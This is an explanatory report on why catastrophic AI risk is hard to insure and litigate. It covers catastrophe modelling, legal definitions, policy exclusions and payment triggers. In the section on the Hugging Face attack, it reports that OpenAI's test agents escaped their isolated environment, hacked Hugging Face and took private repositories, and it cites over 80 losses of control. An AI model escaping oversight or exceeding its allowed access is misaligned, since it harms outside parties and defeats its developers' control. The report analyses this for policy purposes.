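# How missing definitions and risk models hamper liability and insurance for catastrophic AI risk

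## What insurers and courts need to know about a catastrophic risk

Insurance and liability law are the two main ways of deciding who pays for harm. Both are poorly suited to catastrophic AI risk, the chance that an AI system causes or helps cause mass casualties or losses in the billions of dollars or more. To sell cover, an insurer has to define which events it will pay for and estimate how often they will happen and what they would cost. A court needs much of the same information to judge whether an AI developer took enough care. People have spent decades working out the answers for hurricanes, but catastrophic AI events have no settled definition (legal thresholds differ), no claims history and no loss model tested against real events. The question is how far insurance and liability can work without these things, and whether their absence is always the real obstacle.

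### From possible events to a premium

Insurers estimate the cost of rare disasters with a catastrophe model, a computer simulation that produces a loss distribution, which gives the range of possible losses in a year and the probability of each. Saleh's *Catastrophe modeling for a resilient future*, a page from the modelling vendor Moody's, divides such a model into five parts. The event set is a library of simulated and historical disasters with their locations, frequencies and severities. The hazard part gives the likelihood and strength of the physical force, such as the wind speed over one street. Exposure is the property in the disaster's path, and vulnerability is how badly a given wind damages a given type of building. The financial module converts the physical damage into financial losses, applying policy terms such as the policy limit, which is the most the insurer will pay.

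The method owes a great deal to Karen Clark, who founded the modelling firm Applied Insurance Research (AIR, later AIR Worldwide) in 1987. In *A Formal Approach to Catastrophe Risk Assessment and Management*, Clark (1986) argued that past losses are a poor guide to future losses from rare events. Few such losses are on record, and between disasters people move to the coast, building codes change and repairs become more expensive. Her example was the 1906 San Francisco earthquake, which caused losses of $364 million, or $4.5 billion in 1985 dollars, yet some estimates for a repeat in the 1980s exceeded $30 billion.

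So Clark simulated storms instead of using past losses. For each simulated year, her model draws a number of hurricanes reaching the US coast, based on weather records from 1900 to 1985, when 113 hurricanes made landfall. A standard statistical formula for counts fitted those records closely, putting the share of years without a landfall at 30.8%, against 30.2% in the data. The model then draws a landfall point for each storm. Clark smoothed the historical frequencies along the coast because a hurricane can still hit a stretch with none on record. The model also draws each storm's central pressure, radius of strongest winds, forward speed and track angle. From these it calculates a wind speed for every affected zip code and applies a damage factor and a vulnerability factor to the insured values there. The sum is the loss from that storm. The computer repeats this for thousands of simulated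 years.

Two of Clark's assumptions bear on AI. She assumed that the storm variables had stable probability distributions, so weather from 1910 still counted as evidence in 1986. She also relied on meteorologists to set the variables' upper and lower bounds, "somewhat subjectively" in her words, but their judgment filled gaps in a model already based on physics and 86 years of measurements.

A catastrophe model produces an expected annual loss and an exceedance probability curve. The expected annual loss is the average loss per year, with each possible loss weighted by its probability. The curve shows, for each amount, the probability that losses will exceed it in a given year. NAIC's *Catastrophe Models (Property)*, a guide from the association of US state insurance regulators, describes how modellers get the curve by sorting the simulated losses by size. AIR Worldwide's *About Catastrophe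 Models* explains the related idea of a return period. A loss with a 20-year return period has a 5% chance of being exceeded in any one year.

To see how the two numbers differ, suppose that only three events can cause an insurer losses, and that each occurs independently and at most once a year.

| Yearly probability of the event | Loss | Share of expected annual loss | Yearly probability of losing at least this much |
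|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | $10 million | $1 million | 11% |
| 1 in 100 | $200 million | $2 million | 1.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | $5 billion | $5 million | 0.1% |
| All three | | $8 million | |

Of the $8 million, $5 million comes from an event that may never appear in the insurer's records. Over 30 years, there is a 97% chance that the $5 billion event does not occur, and a 72% chance that neither it nor the $200 million event does. An insurer that had seen neither event and averaged its own claims would estimate about $1 million a year, an eighth of the true figure. Quiet years are normal even for ordinary storm portfolios. In a ten-year illustration from AIR Worldwide (2013), the average annual loss was $36 million, and seven of the ten years were below it.

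The expected annual loss also depends heavily on the probability in the table's last row, the $5 billion event. The loss rises to $28 million if the true probability is 1 in 200 and falls to $4 million if it is 1 in 5,000. Thirty years without the event would be unsurprising at either probability, so the record does not show which is right.

A premium has to cover more than the expected loss. Saleh mentions administrative costs, profit margins and regulatory considerations, and an insurer must also be able to pay if the disaster comes early. Collecting $5 billion at $8 million a year would take 625 years, so insurers hold capital or buy reinsurance (insurance against their own large losses) and add the cost to the premium.

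Policy terms can let an insurer quote a price without knowing much about the catastrophe. If the insurer in the example caps its payment at $100 million per event, its expected annual payment drops to $2.1 million, and only $100,000 of that depends on the 1-in-1,000 event. The remaining $5.9 million of expected annual loss stays with the policyholder or, if the policyholder cannot pay, with the victims.

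### Hurricane Andrew

Before 1992 most insurers made no calculation like Clark's. Underwriters had once stuck pins in maps to avoid insuring too many neighbouring buildings, but the practice had largely died out by the 1960s and 1970s (Churney and Ma, 2012). Large losses were few, and many companies relied on their own limited claims experience. According to Insurance Post's *If Hurricane Andrew II hit Miami today*, insurers did not track the locations and values of the properties they covered, and estimated hurricane losses from their premiums. The Actuary's *Insights* records another rule of thumb, doubling the largest historical loss. Hurricane Hugo had cost insurers about $4 billion in 1989, so this rule would have suggested about $8 billion. Insurance & Technology reports that people had somehow settled on $7 billion as the most a hurricane could cost.

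AIR's model gave much larger figures. At the start of the 1992 hurricane season, it estimated that insured losses from a major hurricane hitting Miami would be more than $30 billion, but few people believed it, according to PropertyCasualty360's *Are insurers prepared for Hurricane Andrew II* (2016). On August 24, Hurricane Andrew came ashore near Homestead, about 20 miles south of downtown Miami. Within hours, AIR estimated that insured losses could exceed $13 billion, while the industry's early projections were in the mid-single-digit billions. The final figure was about $15.5 billion, according to Insurance Journal's *When Andrew Returns* (2026).

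Counts of the resulting insurer failures differ. Insurance Journal reports at least 11 insolvencies according to official sources, and at least 16 over 1992 and 1993 according to an industry body. Fortune's *A new way to bet on disasters* (1997) counted 12, with $400 million in unpaid claims. It also reported that State Farm Fire & Casualty, the country's largest home insurer, survived a $4 billion loss only because its parent company put in emergency capital.

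Clark (1992) wrote in *Hurricane Andrew's Message to Insurers*, three months after the storm, that the damage should not have surprised any insurer. She reported that Andrew's maximum winds were nearly identical to Hugo's (meteorologists later moved Andrew up a category). But Hugo had hit South Carolina, while Andrew hit Dade County, which alone had more than half as many people as that entire state. Insurers' main mistake was misjudging their exposure, which they could have looked up.

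The industry then adopted the models. Churney and Ma, writing for a modelling firm, credit them in part with the fact that only three very small Florida insurers failed after the record hurricane seasons of 2004 and 2005. But Florida had also set up a state catastrophe fund, and new reinsurance capital had come in through Bermuda. Good models can still produce different estimates, even for a storm whose path and strength are known. Insurance Journal reports that two of the big modelling firms estimate losses of roughly $100 billion if Andrew repeated its track today, while a third estimates $70 billion.

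Catastrophic AI risk looks harder to model than hurricane risk was in 1991. The comparison helps for exposure, because insurers could ask which of their customers depend on which AI systems, much as they could have asked where the houses stood. It is much weaker for the event set and the hazard, because nobody has 113 AI catastrophes to fit a curve to. The stability assumption also looks doubtful, because developers release new models every few months and attackers, unlike hurricanes, adapt to defences.

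### Risk, uncertainty and ignorance

The economist Frank Knight, in *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921), distinguished risk from uncertainty. With risk, the probabilities are known or people can measure them from many similar cases, as with dice or house fires. With uncertainty, people can name the possible outcomes but have no sound basis for estimating their probabilities. Later writers often add ignorance, where nobody has thought of some of the possible events. An insurer facing risk can fill in every cell of the table above. Under uncertainty, the probability column has blanks or wide ranges, and under ignorance, whole rows are missing.

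The line between risk and uncertainty is less sharp than in Knight's definitions. Clark's model turned what most insurers treated as guesswork into something close to measurable risk, and the same may happen with some AI losses. Where the probability remains uncertain, an insurer can still set a premium by working with a range (such as the $4 million to $28 million above) and adding a charge for the uncertainty, known as an ambiguity loading. Such a premium is expensive and open to dispute.

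Under ignorance, an insurer cannot calculate a loading for an event it has not imagined, so the wording of the contract decides who bears the loss. The buyer bears it if the policy covers only named events, while the insurer bears it, sometimes without realizing, if the policy covers everything it does not exclude. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls the AI version of this "silent-AI exposure", meaning losses that fall under older policies written without considering AI as a cause.

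### Which AI losses fit ordinary insurance

Baruch Berliner's nine criteria, published in 1982, are a standard checklist in insurance theory for whether private insurers can cover a risk. The Geneva Association, an insurance industry research body, applied them to generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code) in October 2025. The table condenses the assessment from its full report (Geneva Association, 2026).

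| Criterion | What insurance requires | Assessment for generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| Randomness of loss | Losses occur by chance | Hard to judge where nobody validates the system's output |
| Maximum possible loss | Insurers can absorb the worst case | Failures in critical sectors could threaten insurers' solvency |
| Average loss | Moderate cost per incident | Potentially high |
| Loss frequency | Enough similar losses to estimate from | Little data now, enough likely in the medium term |
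| Information asymmetry | Insurer and buyer know roughly the same | Insurers struggle to check how firms manage their systems |
| Adequate premiums | Premiums cover losses and buyers can afford them | Extra charges for uncertainty, hard on small firms |
| Acceptable coverage limits | Buyers find the maximum payment worth having | Insurers may hesitate to offer high limits |
| Public policy | Cover fits with social values | Harmful or biased content raises objections |
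| Legal permissibility | Cover complies with the law | Copyright, liability and AI law are still changing |

*Gen AI Risks for Businesses* (Jia, Eling and Wang, 2025), which summarizes the same work, singles out maximum possible loss, average loss and information asymmetry as the worst failures. (A think-tank paper, *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (CSIS, 2026), lists loss frequency instead of average loss, but the association's own summary is the better guide to its findings.) Information asymmetry includes moral hazard, where buyers may take less care once they have cover, and adverse selection, where the buyers with the riskiest systems may be the keenest to buy. Neither problem comes from the lack of a hurricane-style model, since an insurer could have an excellent estimate of the average danger and still be unable to tell a careful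 customer from a careless one.

The Geneva Association's ratings, which it calls "inherently subjective", cover the risks businesses run when they use generative AI: hallucinated facts, copyright claims, data leaks and deepfake fraud. Most of these are everyday losses. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia held Air Canada responsible for its website chatbot, which had wrongly told a grieving customer that he could claim a reduced fare after travelling. The airline had to pay a little over C$800. Such cases are small and mostly separate from one another, and there will be more of them, so insurers can learn how often they happen and what they usually cost. The association expects enough losses to learn from in the medium term, and urges insurers to begin with pilot products instead of waiting for perfect data. Cyber insurance began similarly in the late 1990s, with narrow policies and very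 low limits.

Insurers cannot learn about catastrophic losses from claims in the same way. The claims history will, one hopes, stay empty, and the arithmetic above showed that an empty history is compatible with very different probabilities. Insurers would learn little from thousands of chatbot disputes about the chance that an AI system helps somebody start an epidemic. A growing market in everyday AI cover and the exclusions now spreading through ordinary business policies are therefore both weak evidence about whether catastrophic AI risk is becoming insurable.

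Size alone does not make a loss catastrophic, either. CSIS notes that Anthropic, one of the companies building the most capable AI models, agreed to pay a $1.5 billion legal settlement from its own funds, but that was one company's bill for one dispute. Insurers worry more about accumulation risk, in which a single cause produces claims on many policies at once. Leung and colleagues cite Kevin Kalinich of the broker Aon, who thinks insurers may be able to absorb a very large AI loss at one customer but cannot readily price an AI provider's mistake that reaches many customers together. Leung and colleagues regard the dependence of many products on a few general-purpose "foundation models" as the one new insurability problem among the boundary cases they examine. A loss can still be catastrophic without accumulation, since an attack on one city might kill a great many people but involve few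 policies.

### What a court has to decide

Liability law usually deals with the same events after the harm has happened. Under negligence, the ordinary rule in accident cases, an injured person must show that the defendant owed a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and thereby caused the harm. What counts as reasonable depends partly on how likely the harm was. In a 1947 case, the American judge Learned Hand expressed this as a formula, under which a defendant is negligent for omitting a precaution if its burden was less than the probability of the harm multiplied by the size of the harm. Courts seldom do this calculation literally, but the formula shows where the missing probability would be used in a negligence case.

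Suppose a developer could have eliminated the risk of the $5 billion event in the table by spending $3 million a year. Expert witnesses could honestly disagree about whether the yearly probability was 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 5,000. At 1 in 1,000, the expected harm was $5 million a year and leaving out the precaution was negligent. At 1 in 5,000, the expected harm was $1 million a year and the developer acted reasonably.

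Under strict liability, the court does not need to work out what a reasonable developer would have spent on precautions, because the defendant pays for the harm it caused however careful it was. Many legal systems apply this rule to unusually dangerous activities such as blasting and, in some form, to defective products. The court still needs a rule that identifies which activities are covered, and proof that the AI system caused the harm. The job of estimating the probability of harm shifts from the court to the developer and its insurer, if it has one.

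Both rules work poorly when the defendant is judgment-proof, meaning it cannot pay the damages a court could award. The economist Steven Shavell analysed this problem in 1986. A developer with $1 billion in assets cannot lose more than $1 billion, so the 1-in-1,000 chance of a $5 billion disaster costs it at most $1 million a year in expected damages. The $3 million precaution would save society $5 million a year, but the developer is financially better off skipping it. A perfect loss model would not change this, because the developer's assets would still limit what it could lose. A legal duty to carry insurance might, if an insurer would sell $5 billion of cover and could see whether the developer had taken the precaution.

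## Defining a catastrophic AI event

Before an insurer could sell a developer $5 billion of cover, they would have to agree on which events it covers. Several texts already contain something close to a definition, but none was written to trigger payments to victims. California, New York and Illinois define "catastrophic risk" in laws on frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. The European Union defines "systemic risk", OpenAI defines "severe harm", and insurers define AI itself so that they can exclude it. The minimum loss these texts require ranges from zero to hundreds of billions of dollars.

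### The definitions in use

California's law came first. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, a copy of the statute in a database of AI laws, defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier developer's work with a frontier model will "materially contribute" to harm above a certain size. The minimum is death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage to property or loss of it. (Summaries often give this as 50 deaths, but serious injuries count too.) The harm must also arise from a single incident in which the model does at least one of the following:

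- It gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- It carries out a cyberattack, or what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

The law applies only to models whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations, so a disaster involving a smaller model falls outside it.

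The final amended version of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeats this definition almost word for word, as does the engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315). Only California's law is in force. The other two take effect on January 1, 2027, though some of the Illinois duties, including audits, start a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

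An earlier version of California's bill set the casualty threshold at more than 100 deaths, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) records that the law New York's governor signed in December 2025 set the threshold for "critical harm" at 100 deaths. Legislators then rewrote that law to match California's. All these versions kept the $1 billion figure. The cut from 100 deaths to 50 looks like legislative bargaining, since no loss model could have shown that 50 was the right number.

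The EU AI Act (2024) defines systemic risk, without a numerical threshold, as a risk specific to the most powerful general-purpose models that has a significant impact on the EU market. The impact can come from the models' reach or from harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, and it must be able to spread at scale through products built on the models. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025), which developers sign voluntarily to show that they comply with the act, lists four such risks (weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation) and requires signatories to look for others.

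The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage. OpenAI uses this definition to decide which model abilities to track before release. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules, so the figures may change.

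Insurers' definitions have no minimum loss. Verisk's ISO unit, which writes the standard wording most US commercial insurers use, introduced optional AI exclusions in January 2026 for general liability policies, which pay when a business injures other people or damages their property. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) quotes the definition in the exclusion forms. The definition includes any machine-based system, trained on data, with "the ability to create content or responses", including computer code. According to the newsletter AI Central, one of the two main forms, CG 40 47, removes cover for both physical harm and "personal and advertising injury", such as defamation, while the other, CG 40 48, removes only the latter. The insurer W. R. Berkley has filed a much wider exclusion for "any actual or alleged use" of AI.

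| Text | Purpose | Minimum harm | Link to AI | Single incident? | What falls outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, New York RAISE Act, Illinois SB 315 | Safety plans and incident reports | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage or loss | A frontier model materially contributes through one of the listed kinds of conduct | Yes | Information already public elsewhere; lawful federal activity; lost share value, in at least California and New York |
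| EU AI Act | Extra duties for makers of the most powerful models | No number | Risk specific to those models' capabilities | No | Risks from narrower AI systems, which other parts of the act cover |
| EU Code of Practice | Showing compliance with the act | No number | Four named risks, plus others the developer finds | No | No fixed list |
| OpenAI's framework | Choosing which abilities to track | Thousands killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars | A model's abilities open or widen a route to the harm | Not stated | Smaller harms |
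| Verisk CG 40 47 | Removing cover | None | Harm "arising out of" generative AI | No | AI that does not generate content or responses |
| Verisk CG 40 48 | Removing cover | None | Same | No | Physical harm, which the policy can still cover |
| W. R. Berkley PC 51380 | Removing cover | None | Any actual or alleged use of AI | No | Very little that involves AI |

### Why the numbers differ so much

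Much of the variation arises because mistakes have different consequences in each setting. A developer that reports a harmless incident wastes only some staff time, so a reporting duty can have a low threshold and loose wording. Developers use a safety threshold like OpenAI's before any harm occurs, to focus limited testing on the worst outcomes, and nobody has to prove afterwards that the damage reached $200 billion.

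An insurer wants an exclusion to be broad, because any AI loss that the wording fails to exclude becomes silent cover, which the premium never allowed for. A payment trigger, the condition that must be met before an insurer or a government fund pays, needs the most exact wording, because after an event each side could gain a great deal of money by disputing it.

The word "catastrophic" is also ambiguous. Trout and colleagues use it as insurers do, for losses of roughly hundreds of millions of dollars or more, but note that people in AI policy usually mean harm on the scale of a whole society. An insurance broker and a safety researcher could therefore agree that catastrophic AI risk is growing while thinking of losses that differ by a factor of a thousand.

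A definition written for one setting can therefore work badly in another. The state laws define a risk that must be foreseeable, which makes sense for a law that tells developers what to plan for. If an insurance policy used the same word, the insurer could argue that it owes nothing because nobody could have foreseen the disaster. The victims of an unforeseen event need the money just as much, and the problem of ignorance discussed earlier (events that nobody has imagined) suggests that such events could be among the worst.

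The state definitions do not give injured people a way to claim compensation either. New York's attorney general can seek up to $1 million from a large developer for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones, but the act gives injured people no right to sue under it.

However, company definitions can acquire legal force, because California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them. According to Fortune (2026), the Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed that OpenAI broke its own commitments, and therefore the law, when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. SB 53 also requires these frameworks to address catastrophic risk as the state defines it. A framework built only around losses of hundreds of billions of dollars would leave out events with smaller losses, from $1 billion upwards, that California already treats as catastrophic.

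### The Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their isolated test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Avcioglu (2026), in *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach 'warning shot' over autonomous AI agents*, reports that the agents downloaded four private code repositories between July 11 and 13. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, the agents also accessed five customer datasets, but Hugging Face found no effect on other customer-facing models or data. KQED reported that Hugging Face stopped the intrusion itself, days before OpenAI traced it to its own tests.

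An AI system carried out a cyberattack without human direction and escaped its developer's control, both of which the state definition lists. But nobody died, and nothing reported about the damage suggests a loss near $1 billion. Mission Local reports that Jonathan Snow, a deputy director in California's emergency services office, told a hearing in August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53.

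His answer follows from the law's definition of a "critical safety incident", which a developer must report. The term covers harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about, and death or bodily injury caused by unauthorized access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the model) or by loss of control of a model. None of these applied. The remaining category, which requires no injury, covers a model that uses deceptive techniques against its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

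The agents arguably fit this last category, because OpenAI was testing their hacking ability and had not asked them to break out of the test. It is debatable whether getting past a network barrier is "deceptive", and whether the episode showed a higher risk of a $1 billion catastrophe.

California had considered a wider reporting duty. In September 2025, the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee recorded that amendments had narrowed some kinds of critical safety incident to those that cause actual harm. KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) reports that a year later the legislators behind the three state laws called the attack a "warning shot" in an open letter. OpenAI also asked California to strengthen SB 53.

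Under the EU code, signatories must report within days any serious cybersecurity breach involving their models, regardless of the number of casualties. The attack therefore appears reportable, but it is less clear how far the duty applies, since the model mainly responsible was an unreleased internal OpenAI model.

In November 2026 California's attorney general sued OpenAI over the attack, although it fell below the statutory threshold. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that the suit alleges a public nuisance and violations of the state's unfair competition law. Neither claim requires 50 casualties or $1 billion in losses. OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified. No court has yet tested the allegations.

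If OpenAI's liability policy contained Berkley's exclusion, the insurer could easily justify refusing a claim. Verisk's CG 40 47 would probably apply too, since the agents ran on models that generate text and code. It might make little difference, because the standard US general liability form does not treat electronic data as tangible property and so already offers little cover for stolen files.

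### A $3 billion outage

Suppose a faulty update to a widely used AI model disables software at 5,000 firms for two days. The firms lose $3 billion in total, an average of $600,000 each, and nobody is hurt.

The $3 billion loss is three times the state threshold, although lawyers could dispute whether two days of missed sales is a loss of "property" (the laws include intangible property). The event would fall outside the state definition regardless of the answer or the size of the loss, because a faulty update is neither weapons assistance nor an autonomous crime, and no one has lost control of the model. The three American laws written for catastrophic AI risk therefore exclude from their definitions the accumulation risk that most worries insurers.

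The EU act's definition fits the outage better because it refers to a model's reach and to harm that spreads through the products built on it. But the outage is not one of the code's four named risks, so a developer would have had to identify it separately. A loss of $3 billion is far too small to meet OpenAI's definition.

Verisk's exclusions would hardly matter, since general liability policies do not normally pay for a policyholder's own lost revenue. The claims would go mostly to cyber and technology policies. Leung and colleagues find that cover for AI losses under older policies, including these, often depends on contested wording.

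The state definition has another gap that matters to insurers. If criminals used a model to carry out a $5 billion ransomware attack and supervised it at each step, the model would not be acting without "meaningful human oversight". On a plain reading, the definition would therefore cover the attack only if the model had acted unsupervised. That distinction may help a regulator concentrate on autonomous systems, but the victims' losses would be the same in either case.

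### One definition or several

The best argument for a single definition is that it would let people combine incident counts from different sources. If each insurer and regulator used its own threshold, the same incident might appear in one dataset and be missing from another. California's emergency services office must publish anonymized information about critical safety incidents every year from January 2027, and New York and Illinois follow in 2028 and 2029. Because the three states use the same terms, a modeller could combine their figures after removing incidents that a developer reported to more than one state. Davis Wright Tremaine considers the shared wording a de facto national standard.

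Shared wording also reduces litigation. Trout and colleagues describe how ambiguous terms in cyber insurance and neighbouring lines led to years of litigation, and say that even "cyber event" still has no uniform meaning. They want industry bodies such as ISO and the Lloyd's Market Association to publish model wording for AI early. Such wording is needed because insurers treat AI losses in different ways. RAND's *The Insurability of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) finds them using exclusions, endorsements, express cover or policies that don't mention AI.

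However, the two test cases are evidence against using one threshold for every purpose. If a definition broad enough to make developers report the Hugging Face attack also triggered catastrophe cover, the theft of four code repositories would lead to a payout. If the threshold were raised to suit a catastrophe fund, regulators would not receive reports of that kind of incident. A high reporting threshold also leaves the risk models with too little data. California's first annual report may contain very little, because most of its categories require death, injury or a billion-dollar loss.

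A reasonable compromise is to standardize the facts and let each institution set its own threshold. Every report, insurance policy and statute could describe in the same terms what the model did, which version it was, who was operating it, when the harm began and how much was lost. A regulator could then ask for reports of every loss of control, while an insurer excluded losses above $500 million and a government fund paid for losses above $10 billion (both figures are illustrative). California requires a state department to recommend updates each year to the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", but this requirement does not cover "catastrophic risk".

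### Drafting a payment trigger

A usable trigger must specify what makes a loss an AI loss. Leung and colleagues observe that AI can be the cause of a loss, the tool used to bring it about, the product that failed, or part of the background. Suppose a water company's control software fails because an engineer installed untested code written by an AI model. Berkley's "any actual or alleged use" clearly includes this failure. Under "materially contribute", the water company, the engineer's employer and the model's developer could each argue about whether it qualifies.

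Broad wording protects the insurer in an exclusion but exposes it in a policy that promises to pay for AI losses. As AI spreads through ordinary software, such a policy could cover nearly every software failure. US courts also tend to read ambiguous insurance wording against the company that drafted it. An insurer that reuses its exclusion wording to define what it covers may therefore sell far more cover than it intended.

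Even a clearly worded causation clause can't be applied without evidence of what caused the loss. Trout and colleagues discuss an exclusion for faults in the foundation model on which a customer's product is built. An investigator would have to distinguish such a fault from the customer's own mistakes, for example by rerunning the same inputs on the model alone and checking the customer's data and instructions. Trout and colleagues say this is often impossible without proper technical logs, and they expect few claims to be large enough to justify the work. A catastrophe would justify it, but the evidence may be gone by then, particularly if an AI agent was reacting to a web page that has since changed. A contract could address this by requiring developers to keep logs and presuming that the model contributed to the loss if they cannot produce them.

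#### One event or many

Insurance contracts usually apply limits and deductibles (the part of a loss the policyholder pays first) to each event, and an aggregation clause determines which losses count as one event. Trout and colleagues recall the dispute over whether the 2001 attacks on the Twin Towers were one event or two. The leaseholder had about $3.5 billion of cover per occurrence, so two occurrences could have doubled the payout. Courts found a single occurrence for insurers that had agreed to a form grouping all losses from one cause or one series of similar causes. For other insurers, whose agreements did not define "occurrence", a jury found two.

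Splitting an AI outage into separate events could eliminate cover instead of doubling it. Suppose one insurer covers 1,000 of the 5,000 firms in the example and owes each of them $600,000, or $600 million in total. Its reinsurer has agreed to pay losses above $100 million per event, up to $500 million. If the outage is one event, the reinsurer pays $500 million and the insurer pays $100 million. If each firm's failure is a separate event, each $600,000 loss is far below the $100 million threshold, so the reinsurer pays nothing and the insurer bears the whole $600 million.

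The usual tests for grouping losses are closeness in time and place, but Trout and colleagues doubt that these suit digital losses. They suggest naming the unifying factor in the contract, for instance by stating whether similar errors from one bad dataset are a single loss. The state laws require a "single incident" but don't define "incident", which leaves it unclear how to count cases like the Hugging Face attack. Mission Local reports that about 700 agents took part, and their actions could count as one attack, as 700, or as part of a longer series of escapes.

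#### The time window

Reinsurers of storm damage use an hours clause, which groups the losses within a fixed period, often 72 hours for wind, into one event. This would work for a two-day outage, but much less well for a model that gives subtly wrong engineering advice for eight months, because the resulting failures could be spread over years.

The contract also has to specify which date counts. The agents attacked Hugging Face between July 11 and 13, and OpenAI detected suspicious activity on July 19. A policy that expired on July 15 would cover the attack if coverage depends on the date of the act, but not if it depends on the date of discovery. Deadlines under the reporting laws run from when the developer finds out. California allows 15 days after discovery, while New York and Illinois allow 72 hours once the developer knows enough to form a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred.

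#### Near misses

Near misses create no loss to pay for, but they are the best data an insurer is likely to get. California's complaint alleges that OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times and had publicly reported 27 incidents by the time of the suit. IBTimes UK points out that this does not mean there were 80 successful attacks. Records of 80 such incidents, describing what stopped each one, would still be far more useful to a modeller than an empty record of catastrophes. Insurers can make prompt notice of near misses a condition of cover and so get this information without paying for the near misses themselves. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) goes further and proposes a special liability category, the "Critical AI Occurrence", that would include events that could easily have caused a catastrophe.

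### Official certification

Someone has to decide whether the trigger has been met, and index insurance is one way to limit the human judgment involved. It pays when a measurement agreed in advance passes a set level, whatever the policyholder lost. For example, an outage policy could pay after a named AI provider has been offline for 24 hours. The drawback is basis risk, the chance that the payout and the real loss differ. It is also hard to think of an index for a disease outbreak that an AI system helped to start.

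The main American model for an official decision is the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after insurers withdrew terrorism cover following the September 11 attacks. The federal government shares insurers' losses from an "act of terrorism", and an act qualifies only if the Secretary of the Treasury certifies it, in consultation with the Secretary of Homeland Security and the Attorney General. The act must be violent or dangerous, generally cause damage in the United States, and be part of an effort to coerce the population or the government. The Secretary cannot certify it if total insured property and casualty losses are $5 million or less.

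The Secretary's decision on certification is final and no court can review it. This prevents hundreds of insurers from ending up with conflicting judgments about the same attack, like those over the number of occurrences at the Twin Towers. Insurers can also refer to certification in their policies, for example by excluding certified acts for customers who decline terrorism cover.

But the statute sets no deadline for the decision, and the Treasury has never certified an act, not even the Boston Marathon bombing of 2013, for which federal prosecutors charged the surviving bomber with using a weapon of mass destruction. The insured losses were small and may not have passed the $5 million minimum. Businesses that had declined terrorism cover could benefit from the lack of certification, because an exclusion for certified acts does not apply to uncertified ones. After a larger attack, policyholders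 and insurers might wait months to learn which of them bears the loss. The decision would also rest with an official whose department has to pay if the act is certified.

The terrorism act itself would cover few AI disasters. It requires that the event be caused by people who intend to coerce, so neither the Hugging Face attack nor the $3 billion outage could qualify. An attack by a group that used an AI model to make a biological weapon might qualify, but because of the group's motives, regardless of what the model contributed.

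An official certifying AI events would face a harder factual question than the Treasury does when it certifies acts of terrorism. Terrorists often claim responsibility, and investigators can usually establish that a bomb went off. Establishing whether a model materially contributed to an epidemic or a market crash may require logs that only the developer holds. Hugging Face had announced the intrusion by July 16, but OpenAI did not connect it to its own agents until several days later, even though OpenAI controlled the test and had every record. A certifying body would need a legal right to developers' records and a default rule for handling claims if it has not decided within, say, 90 days.

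## Listing scenarios that have never happened

The legal definitions set the boundaries of a catastrophe, but a loss model needs a list of specific events within those boundaries. An analyst has to describe all the possible outcomes, including the one where nothing goes wrong, before assigning them probabilities that add up to one. This was easy for Clark's hurricane model because every event was a storm.

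Past losses do not show which AI catastrophes to list. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, contrast this with drug safety. Regulators who worry that a new drug will damage the liver already know what liver damage looks like, so they mainly have to find out how often the drug causes it. Nobody has a comparable record of AI-assisted epidemics. Analysts who rely on history run into what the writer Nassim Taleb calls the Lucretius problem, the belief that the worst past event is the worst possible one. The insurers' old rule of doubling the largest past hurricane loss allowed for a larger loss, but it could not have identified a new kind of disaster.

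### The model in *Dark Speculation*

Carpenter and colleagues propose that one group write a detailed account of a catastrophe that has not happened, and that a second group, made up of experienced underwriters, estimate its probability and cost. An agency would then publish the scenario with a revised estimate of the total risk, and the process would start again with a new scenario.

The paper sorts catastrophic events into three classes: observed events, which have happened; imagined events, which somebody has described but which have not happened; and unimagined events, which nobody has described. An event can move from unimagined to imagined and from imagined to observed, but never back. History would eventually reveal every possible event, but too slowly to be useful, so scenario writing is meant to turn unimagined events into imagined ones sooner.

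Each scenario must describe the people and AI systems involved, what they do, in what order and in what circumstances. The most useful scenarios also include a point where a different decision would have prevented the loss, because a government or developer could intervene there.

Carpenter and colleagues model the losses as a compound Poisson process, a standard insurance model in which disasters arrive at random and each causes a loss of random size:

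X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Zₙ, where n = N(t)

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| t | Length of the period, in years |
| N(t) | Number of catastrophes in the period |
| Z₁, Z₂ and so on | Loss from the first catastrophe, the second, and so on |
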